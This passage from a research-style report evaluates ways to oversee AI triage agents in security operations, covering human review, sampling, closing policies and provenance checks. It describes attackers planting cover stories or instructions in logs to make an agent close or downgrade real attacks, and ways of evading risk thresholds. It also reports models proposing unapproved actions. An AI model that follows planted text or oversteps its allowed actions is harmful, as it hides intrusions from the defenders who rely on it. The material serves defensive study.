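| Harmless, agent wrong | 54% | 48% |

The phishing emails in the first two rows came from the same small pool. Control analysts missed about the same share in both rows, but Aware analysts missed nearly four times as many when the agent's verdict was wrong. Each analyst saw only one false "not malicious" verdict, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about 9 of 52. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 34% to 59% and 9% to 30%), but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

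Bono found no sign that analysts accepted the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. Aware analysts accepted 54% of the false ones, but 48% of control analysts called the same emails malicious unprompted. The groups were small, so the true rate for aware analysts could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 25 points higher than the control group's. Aware analysts also spent about 50% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

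The trial's rules made it sensible for analysts to defer to the agent to some extent. Bono told the Aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time. Analysts earned four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay depended on both points and speed. If *p* is the chance that an email is malicious, answering "malicious" earns 4*p* points on average and answering "not malicious" earns 1 − *p*, so "malicious" is the better answer only when *p* is above 20%. A "not malicious" verdict put *p* at 5%, so an analyst needed fairly good evidence to overrule it. A company that tells its staff how accurate its agent is should expect them to reason similarly.

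### Is it worth reviewing harmless verdicts?

Bono concludes that reviewing the agent's harmless verdicts takes time and catches few mistakes, because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway. Bono therefore recommends letting the agent resolve those emails itself, as Microsoft's product already does. Under that arrangement, analysts in the Aware group found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group, assuming the agent makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more phishing in the queue, they still found 3.1 times as many.

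The less accurate agent in that calculation catches 80% of phishing emails, so it would wrongly close about one in five. Bono says the 80% figure is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. At that accuracy, the agent and its analysts together found 70% of the phishing emails, compared with 79% for the control group, and the difference could be due to chance after Bono adjusted for experience. This is a fair argument for the agent as a whole, but it doesn't show that the emails it closes aren't worth checking.

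Bono's figures allow an estimate of what checking them would add. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are phishing, close to the 12% in Bono's sample. If the agent catches 80% of these, and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, it closes 880 emails, including 24 phishing emails. Analysts could then review all 880 with or without seeing the verdict:

| | No review | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden |
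|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly closed phishing emails found | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Harmless emails flagged by mistake | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Hours of review | 0 | 26 | 35 |

The hours are based on Bono's average times for harmless emails, 1.8 minutes with the agent and 2.4 minutes without it. Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.

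Either kind of review takes about two hours for each phishing email it finds. Many companies would reasonably consider that too long for routine phishing, but it might be worthwhile for a possible reverse shell. When the verdict is hidden, reviewers find 50% more phishing emails, but they also raise 180 more false alarms, each of which somebody has to check again.

The trial therefore also supports the conclusion, different from Bono's, that review was weak because analysts saw the verdict first. The two conclusions are compatible, since a company might let its agent close most emails unreviewed and still hide the verdict from whoever checks a sample of them.

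The 17% is only a rough guide to how such a reviewer would perform, because the control group differed from the Aware group in more than not seeing a verdict. The control group saw its emails in random order, while the Aware group saw the false "not malicious" verdict somewhere in a run of 20 emails. The other 19 were harmless, which might have made the analysts less watchful. The Blind group saw emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered.

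A bigger limitation is that the trial planted errors but had no attacker. The phishing emails were real, but nobody had written them to get past a triage agent and then a reviewer. The false reasons came from unrelated emails. In an induced closure, the intruder puts the false explanation in the evidence itself, so a reviewer who can't see the verdict will still read the story about planned maintenance. Reviewers may well miss more than 17% of such cases.

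There is very little evidence on whether human review catches false closures. Rheault et al. (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, call human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in that field. In the only directly relevant test they found, which had a sample of ten, experts judged deceptive threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

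### Why reviewers accept a wrong explanation

A closing note gives the reviewer a reason for the verdict, and a plausible reason can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output from an AI tool if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. A cover story in the log gives the agent material for such an explanation.

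The form of the explanation also matters. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triage simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Each person handled 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
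| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Most closing notes take the form of written reasoning, which people read fastest and novices tended to trust too much. Explaining what would have changed the recommendation led to better decisions but took more effort. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not test how people decide without a recommendation, and the accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of these explanations is better than hiding the verdict.

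For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, people skip a review because it's easier, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Participants also blamed time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. The interviews can't measure how many attacks people miss as a result.

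University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports, from a study based on 32 interviews, that confidence in AI tools rises after visible successes and falls after errors. But a false closure usually produces no visible error, so analysts may keep gaining confidence in an agent that is missing attacks.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions, at least in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the readers were deferring to fairly unreliable advice.

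A team also can't rely on reviewers to know when they have been careless. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

### Review in a working SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Their agent investigated alerts at a university's SOC and drafted the closing reports, but couldn't close anything itself. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets over about three months. They reused at least part of the draft in 98 tickets but kept the agent's verdict in only 72. The researchers take this as a sign that the analysts did not trust it blindly.

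When analysts disagreed with the agent, they nearly always made the verdict less serious. Judging from the published counts, they did so in 34 tickets and made it more serious in only two. In all seven outright conflicts, the agent had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts.

| Agent's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Treated as malicious |
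|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

All 38 may have been correct. Most alerts are harmless, and these analysts knew their network well. For example, they closed 15 uncertain alerts about a type of web tunnel that students there often set up. The study mostly shows that the analysts were good at overruling alarms. Because nobody independently rechecked the tickets, it can't show how many attacks they would have caught if the agent had wrongly called those attacks benign.

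One analyst did catch an invented detail, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked real in the draft, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from. After the researchers added automatic screenshots of each lookup, analysts became much more willing to use the agent, because its language model could not have made up the images. However, screenshots do not protect against a false explanation that an attacker has planted in a genuine log.

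### How to hide the verdict

Research outside security supports making people decide before they see an AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied less on the advice if they had to commit to an answer first. The AI's explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was much easier than working it out alone.

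*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, they adopted a wrong answer more often than not. People who worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

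In a case system, the closing note, the classification, the closed status and any severity the agent lowered all reveal its verdict, so the team has to hide them all from reviewers. Even then, reviewers will know the verdict if they receive only cases the agent closed, so the team also has to mix in cases the agent left open.

The team could also add old, confirmed attacks, much as Bono planted errors. The share of these that reviewers miss would give a rough estimate of the share of false closures they miss. A good estimate would need far more than ten attacks, including some with cover stories, because ordinary attacks would not test whether reviewers believe a false explanation.

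Reviewers should also be able to run their own searches, in case the agent searched for the wrong address. After recording a decision, they can look at the agent's verdict and evidence, which may include something they overlooked. This would help reduce the extra false alarms.

### What a random sample can catch

Few teams could afford to review every closure this way, so most would check a sample. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard for company auditors in the United States, separates two reasons why such a check can fail. The sample may not contain the error, or the auditor may examine the error and fail to recognise it. For a single false closure, the chance of success is therefore:

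chance of catching it = share of closures reviewed × chance that the reviewer recognises it

In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the verdict recognised 54% of wrongly cleared phishing emails, while the control group, which didn't see it, recognised 83% of the same kind of email. If a team reviews 5% of closures, its chance of catching a given false closure is therefore 2.7% (0.05 × 0.54) with the verdict shown and 4.2% (0.05 × 0.83) with it hidden. Hiding the verdict helps, but a 5% sample still misses about 96% of false closures. To have an even chance of catching a given false closure, the team would have to review 60% of all closures with the verdict hidden, or 93% with it shown.

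The odds are better if the intruder needs several false closures. If *s* is the share reviewed and *d* the chance that a reviewer recognises an attack, the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent closures is 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ:

| False closures from one intrusion | 5% reviewed, verdict shown | 5% reviewed, verdict hidden | 25% reviewed, verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
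| 3 | 8% | 12% | 50% |
| 10 | 24% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 56% | 72% | More than 99% |

Review results for closures from one intrusion are rarely independent, since the same cover story might deceive every reviewer or none. This makes little difference in a small sample, which will seldom include more than one of the ten closures. If one story had an 83% chance of failing with all reviewers and a 17% chance of deceiving them all, the chance of catching the intrusion would fall only from 35% to 33%. It matters more in a large sample, because that chance could not exceed 83%, however many closures the team reviewed.

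The chance of catching false closures also depends on whether the team samples alerts or incidents. If the ten alerts belong to one incident and the agent closes them together, a team that samples incidents gets one opportunity to find them instead of ten. Its chance of finding them would be back near 4%, though ten alerts grouped together might be easier to recognise as an attack.

### Measuring errors is a different task

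A random sample is much better for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent closes 20,000 cases a month, 200 of them (1%) wrongly, and the team reviews a random 1,000 with the agent's verdict hidden. The sample should contain about ten false closures, and reviewers would recognise about eight. After correcting for the misses, the team would estimate an error rate of around 1%, with a margin of roughly half a percentage point below and somewhat more above. But if the reviewers performed like Bono's control group, they would also flag roughly 350 harmless cases, which the team would have to investigate before it could make that estimate.

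One induced closure would raise the true error rate from 1% to 1.005%, too small a change for a sample of this size to detect. If the agent closed 200,000 cases a month, reviewing 1,000 of them would still estimate the error rate nearly as well, because precision depends mainly on the number reviewed. But the chance of catching one particular false closure would fall from 4.2% to 0.4%, because that depends on the share reviewed. A company can therefore estimate its agent's accuracy well and still have almost no chance of noticing a targeted attack.

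Nuclear inspectors plan their samples with a deliberate opponent in mind. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item, assuming there are enough defects for someone to have removed a significant quantity of nuclear material. A security team could similarly ask how many false closures an intruder would need. One may be enough, which would make sampling less reassuring than it is for nuclear material.

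### Reviewing the riskiest closures

A team can improve its odds of catching false closures by reviewing some closures more often than others. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a published set of SOC procedures, combines small random checks every day with a weekly review of particular alert types or other chosen themes.

Suppose an agent closes 1,000 cases a day, and the team can review 50 and considers 100 of the closures risky. It could review 40 of the risky ones and 10 of the other 900. With the verdict hidden, its chance of catching a false closure would be 33% in the risky group and less than 1% elsewhere, compared with 4.2% under purely random sampling. If half of all false closures were in the risky group, the team would catch 17% of them overall. If only a tenth were, focusing on that group would catch no more than random sampling, because false closures would be no more common there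 than elsewhere.

Severe alerts belong in that group because missing one does more harm. So do closures with warning signs. For example, Tsegai and colleagues linked closures that followed only empty searches to missed attacks. It also makes sense to favour closures that leave no other alert open for the same machine or account, because these may be the cases Canale counted as lost.

An intruder who learns how the team chooses cases can target the other 900, so the random checks are worth keeping. The team should probably also change its risk criteria from time to time without announcing the changes. When the team estimates the agent's error rate, it has to weight its results. In this example, each false closure found in the risky sample represents 2.5 in that group, while each one found in the other sample represents 90.

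A sample is more valuable if finding one false closure prompts a wider search. Wirespeed, a company that automates security operations for its customers, says that it fails a whole batch if the sample contains a single missed attack, and staff then review every detection in the batch by hand. This takes a lot of work, and a large SOC might limit the search to related closures. A reviewer who catches one of the intruder's ten false closures could then lead the team to the other nine.

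## Which limits on closing cases work, and what do they cost?

The best-tested limit is a closing policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model that decide which cases it may close. In the most complete system Canale simulated, these rules sent 80% of detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so even a completely manipulated model could have hidden only the other 20%. The rules also added a few false positives a day. The policy doesn't help with attacks that raise no alert, and Canale didn't test it on downgrades, merges or notes.

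### Two thresholds

Canale's detection software gives every alert a risk score between 0 and 1 before the model reads anything. Each suspicious signal about a person or machine has a weight *w*, which raises the current risk *r*:

new risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

For example, two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give a risk of 0.8, and a third with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.9. Signals from rules that fire often get lower weights, and the risk halves every six hours.

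Under the closing policy, the model needs a confidence of at least 0.9, up from 0.7, to close an alert, and it must not close any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. A cover story can affect the model's answer and stated confidence, but the model does not influence the risk score.

Canale first added the policy to flash-lite, the weaker of the two Gemini models:

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
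|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed | 31 of 59 | 17 of 59 |
| Cases lost | 17 of 39 | 11 of 39 |
| False positives a day | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| All alerts reaching analysts a day | 22 | 36 |
| Success of the adaptive attacker within eight tries | 56% | 30% |

At ten minutes each, the 4.6 extra false positives would take an analyst about 45 minutes a day. The other nine or so extra alerts concerned real attacks and were worth reading. A real company has far fewer attacks than the simulation, so nearly all of its extra alerts would be false.

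This is a modest improvement, since 11 of the 39 detected attacks still disappeared. For Gemini 4, the policy cut the adaptive attacker's success from 17% to 8%, but that is a drop from four cases to two and may be due to chance. Canale prints six successful cover stories, and three of them also got past the policy, so a good story can evidently make a model confident in a wrong conclusion.

### A pipeline built around the policy

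Canale then designed a complete detection system in which the model has less to decide:

1. A rare and severe signal, such as a program breaking out of its container, goes straight to analysts. The rule behind it must score at least 0.9 and fire fewer than five times a day.
2. Any other alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model reads the remaining alerts and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

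The system also links people, devices and services that appear in the same events, and passes 40% of a signal's weight to anything linked to the signal's source. One attack therefore tends to raise several alerts across the accounts and machines it touches.

Over three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks, the detection software found 127. Of these, 102 reached analysts under the first two rules, which left 25 for the model to decide. Canale tried several models in that position:

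| Model | False positives a day | Cases lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass of supervised training | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, two passes of supervised training | 10.2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 removed two thirds of the false positives without losing a case, but with only 25 cases, its true loss rate could be as high as 13%. The model that removed the most false positives lost 15 of the 25 cases, and a team that chose the model leaving the fewest alerts in the queue would have picked it.

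The confidence threshold did nothing to restrain the Qwen models, because they gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, the figure Canale had put in all their training examples. Only the rules based on risk stopped them from closing cases that were attacks. This is a good reason not to base a policy on confidence alone, since a threshold works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

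Canale removed parts of the system to measure how much the closing policy contributed. The thresholds kept Gemini 4 from missing four of the 127 attacks but added 2.5 false positives a day. Applying the risk rule before calling the model cut the number of calls by 19% without changing any outcomes. The way the software combined signals had a much larger effect. In one of the three periods, Gemini 4 escalated 37% of all attacks when it received alerts from the simpler software and 67% when it received them from the new software, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

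The policy therefore added little to a good model under ordinary conditions. It is useful because it limits what a model can do when the model is bad or an attacker has learned to mislead it.

### Why a second alert helps more than a better model

Gemini 4 closed 109 of the 395 alerts that showed it attack events (about 28%), but it lost none of the 25 cases because each attack had another alert that stayed open.

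Suppose that a model wrongly closes 28% of attack alerts and that its verdicts are independent. The chance that it closes every alert about an attack is then 0.28ⁿ for *n* alerts. The last column shows the same chance for a model that makes half as many mistakes:

| Alerts about the attack | Model closes 28% | Model closes 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.3% |

Using a model twice as good halves the risk of missing an attack that raised a single alert. Adding a second alert cuts that risk by nearly three quarters with the same model.

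Real alerts are less independent than this. In Canale's system, one suspicious event can raise the risk of several linked accounts, and the model may misread that event each time it appears. If an attacker put a cover story in the event, it would also appear each time. Against a deliberate attacker, the number of alerts therefore matters less than whether at least one is based on evidence the attacker can't write.

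In 17 of the 25 attacks left to the model, the attacker could not write to any field in the alerts the model read. Canale tested the adaptive attacker on seven of the other eight. It wrote one story per attack into every field it controlled and had four rounds of feedback. It hid none of the attacks, but with only seven attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 35%. Canale left out the eighth attack because Gemini 4 closed its only alert when asked about it again, with no text added.

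Several alerts about one attack also make more work. The complete system opened 4.3 files per detected attack (a file holds all the alerts about one account or machine within a day), compared with 1.2 for ordinary detection rules. Most teams would want to merge them, and Canale recommends this but did not build it. Merging might remove the protection, because if the software groups all the alerts into one incident and the agent can resolve it, one mistaken verdict closes them all, as it would in Defender. To keep the benefit, a team could let the agent close only individual alerts and keep the incident open until all its alerts are closed. Microsoft's triage agent already works alert by alert.

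### Where the protection ends

Canale fixed the design and then generated three new simulated periods. The detection software found 128 of 216 attacks, and Gemini 4 lost four of those 128. That is only 3%, but it means the earlier perfect result was partly luck.

Detection is a larger weakness. Canale had tuned the rules on 16 types of attack. In the first three periods, the complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten types (17%). A closing policy can't help when an attack never raises an alert. Attacks that do raise one may still get a low risk score, in which case their handling depends on the model. Canale suggests also forbidding automatic closure when an alert contains signals absent from the model's training data, but didn't test this rule.

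An attacker who knows the thresholds could also stay below them. The 80% figure describes simulated attackers who did not try to keep their risk scores down. An intruder could spread the attack over several days, since risk scores fade within hours, or avoid the few actions that trigger the severe rules.

Intruders could also exploit the discount for rules that fire often. When Canale simulated a company that installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the software found only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%, because "new program" had become a weak signal. An intruder able to set off a rule repeatedly might weaken it in the same way, although the repeated signals could also expose the intruder.

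### Checking where an action's details come from

A different kind of limit restricts what an agent can put into a request. Nguyen studied a working security system in which a language model reads logs and changes firewall rules without human approval. In three of eight attack scenarios, text in the logs caused the undefended system to take a harmful action, such as blocking the network's own gateway. Nguyen then required every detail of an action to come from a trusted field that ordinary software had extracted from the data, never from text the model wrote. With the full defence, none of the eight attacks succeeded. Eight scenarios with one model in one installation are too few to estimate how often the defence would fail.

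Nguyen's harmful actions were firewall changes, where the details matter most, because blocking the wrong address can cut off a network. Applied to cases, the rule would work unevenly:

- **Closure:** The case number would have to come from the alert under triage, so text in one alert could not get the agent to close another. But a false closure of the alert itself uses the correct number and would pass.
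- **Downgrade:** If the severity had to come from the detection tool, the agent could not lower it.
- **Merge:** Both case numbers would have to come from a trusted list of related cases, so the agent could not choose an arbitrary partner.
- **Note:** Free text would break the rule altogether. The agent could fill in a template with trusted values, which would be safer and less informative.

The rule therefore suits the two writes a triage agent can most easily do without. To limit closures, the check has to cover the evidence for an action as well as its details. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington) describes Agent-Lock, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It gives each source of evidence a trust score and blocks a high-impact action unless the supporting evidence comes from a source that scores high enough. In ten synthetic incidents with instructions planted in the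 logs, eight of the instructions worked without this check and none worked with it. The full system blocked 6% of valid actions.

Those eight successes are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, in which a version that checked only the format of an action made errors in 18% of the incidents designed to mislead it. Addington also tested response actions, such as disconnecting a machine, rather than closures. But the idea transfers well to closures. An agent could close the web server incident only if the deployment system showed a matching job, regardless of any comment in the command. The cost would probably exceed 6%, because many harmless alerts have no independent record to confirm them.

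Such a check is only as reliable as its trusted source. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a system that withholds dangerous tools from an agent until a trusted value authorises them. Across 240 trials, it reports, planted instructions never succeeded while the value was genuine, but succeeded 25% of the time once the attacker could forge it. An intruder who opens a maintenance ticket from a stolen account has forged much the same kind of authorisation.

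The check also has to run outside the model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) argues that labelling each piece of text with its origin and asking the model to refuse untrusted requests is not enough. It describes a separate program that blocks any consequential action whose origin it can't establish. Results on triage support this, since even the best prompt-level defence Pandey and Bhujang tested let through 11.8% of attacks on average.

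### Rules in the prompt and rules outside it

Writing the rules into the prompt can make a model break them more often. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested two models by asking them for response plans to 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC. Some actions, such as restoring a machine to service, needed approval. Adding the rules to the prompt reduced the share of plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

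A simple program that checked the finished plans removed all 466 unapproved actions without removing any step that the company's analysts had taken in the same incidents. This is limited evidence that the check leaves useful actions in place, because 431 of the 466 actions were restorations, and none of the analysts' recorded plans contained a restoration.

None of the five actions that Barbieri and colleagues permitted changes a case. A program can delete an unapproved restoration from a plan without creating work for anyone, but when it blocks a closure, the case stays open and someone has to read it. The researchers also considered sending the 466 actions to people for approval instead of deleting them, which would have meant more than one request for every two plans. Every blocked closure creates such a request.

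The system built by Koutidis and colleagues restricts the model to a short list of actions and checks the details of each one. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, all of which waited for manual approval. Some were allowed under these limits but wrong. For example, when an attacker misused a valid account, the model proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

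A list of permitted actions would stop a triage agent from merging cases or lowering their severity if those actions weren't on it. It would not prevent false closures, because the agent has to be allowed to close cases to do its job. The screening layer that Koutidis and colleagues placed around the model takes computing time instead of analyst time. It raised the median delay from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, so one machine handling 3,000 alerts in sequence would need about 12 hours. That is tolerable for triage, but the layer is designed to detect instructions, so it may not help against cover stories that contain none.

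### Simpler limits

The table lists five rules that a team can use to restrict its agent without a new detection system, with rough estimates of what each would cost. The evidence for these rules is mostly indirect, because none of the experiments described so far measured their effect on the records of a working case system.

| Limit | Which write it stops | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change severity | Every downgrade by the agent | Seconds for each rating that needs correcting |
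| The agent can't merge unrelated cases | Merges between cases with no shared user, device or address | A few minutes for each refused merge that was justified |
| The agent proposes closures and an analyst makes them | Some false closures | About 30 hours per 1,000 closures |
| A second person approves the closure of severe cases | Some false closures of severe cases | About 8 hours per 50 closures |
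| A closure takes effect only after a day | False closures followed by another alert | Little, unless later alerts cancel many closures |

None of the five limits stops the agent from writing a false note. A team can reduce the harm by having the case system label the agent's notes and mark any statement that came from a field an attacker can write to. This requires no approvals, but analysts would have to read the labels.

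### Taking away writes the agent doesn't need

Blocking downgrades is the limit that interferes least with the agent's work, and it prevents the change that is hardest to notice. Most triage agents have little reason to lower a severity rating, since they can close a harmless alert or leave it open. Defender's API accepts a status and a severity in the same request, so the team may need a small program between the agent and the case system that rejects any request to lower the severity.

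Banning merges between unrelated cases also causes little disruption, but it has the same gap as the audit check for such merges and would allow the merge in the web server example. A stricter team could stop the agent from merging cases at all. Defender would still merge some cases automatically, so the agent should also leave any recently merged case open until an analyst has looked at it. A complete ban is much easier to justify in systems such as TheHive and Cortex, where a merge deletes original records.

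### Adding people

If the agent can only propose closures, an analyst has to approve every one. In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent's help spent 1.8 minutes on a harmless email. At that rate, 1,000 closures would take 30 hours, and security alerts may well take longer. Canale simulated a similar choice in responding to attacks. With a person reviewing every alert, the team handled 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model could isolate machines and close alerts itself, the team had only 6 reviews a day and contained attacks faster, after a median of 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17.

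Approval is also weaker than it looks, since analysts in Bono's trial accepted 46% of the false "not malicious" verdicts they saw. A proposal-only rule could therefore use up most of the time the agent was meant to save and still let nearly half of the false closures through under an analyst's name. The rule makes most sense for a trial period or for a few types of alert that the agent handles badly.

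Requiring a second person only for severe cases takes less staff time than requiring one for every case. If 50 of 1,000 daily closures are severe and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks take about eight hours, or one analyst's shift. Two people who each miss 17% of attacks would both miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but still about 17% if the same cover story deceives everyone who reads it. The second person should therefore decide without seeing the first decision, and should check the story against a record the intruder couldn't write to.

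The rule also needs to use the highest severity that the case has ever had, so that a downgrade can't bypass it.

### Delaying the closure

A delay can limit closures without requiring a person to review each one. When the agent marks an alert as ready to close, the case system hides it from the main queue and waits a day before closing it. If another alert appears on the same account or machine during that day, the system cancels the closure and shows both alerts to an analyst.

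On the web server, the agent might accept a cover story for the encoded command at 14:03. Seven minutes later, the reverse shell alert would cancel the pending closure, and an analyst would see the two alerts together. If the incident had been closed immediately, Defender might have put the reverse shell alert in a new incident without the first alert.

A delay helps only if the intruder sets off another alert before it ends. Canale's results suggest that this happens in many detected attacks, at least when the software watches several systems. If an attack sets off only one alert, the delay just postpones the false closure. The harmless deployment software may also set off another alert every night and cancel one closure after another, so the team would have to exempt familiar alerts, as in the audit check described earlier.

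A pending closure is also easier to undo than a finished one, because it hasn't yet cancelled any response tasks or triggered any workflows. For actions that take effect immediately, Addington has the agent submit an undo plan with each request. For a closure, that plan would have to list the old status and the tasks, deadlines and linked tickets to restore.

Agent-Lock also passes the next decision to a person after an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. A triage agent could have a similar limit, such as three closures a day for any one account. This would catch an intruder who needs many false closures, but not one who needs a single closure. The busiest accounts would also reach the limit every morning on harmless alerts.
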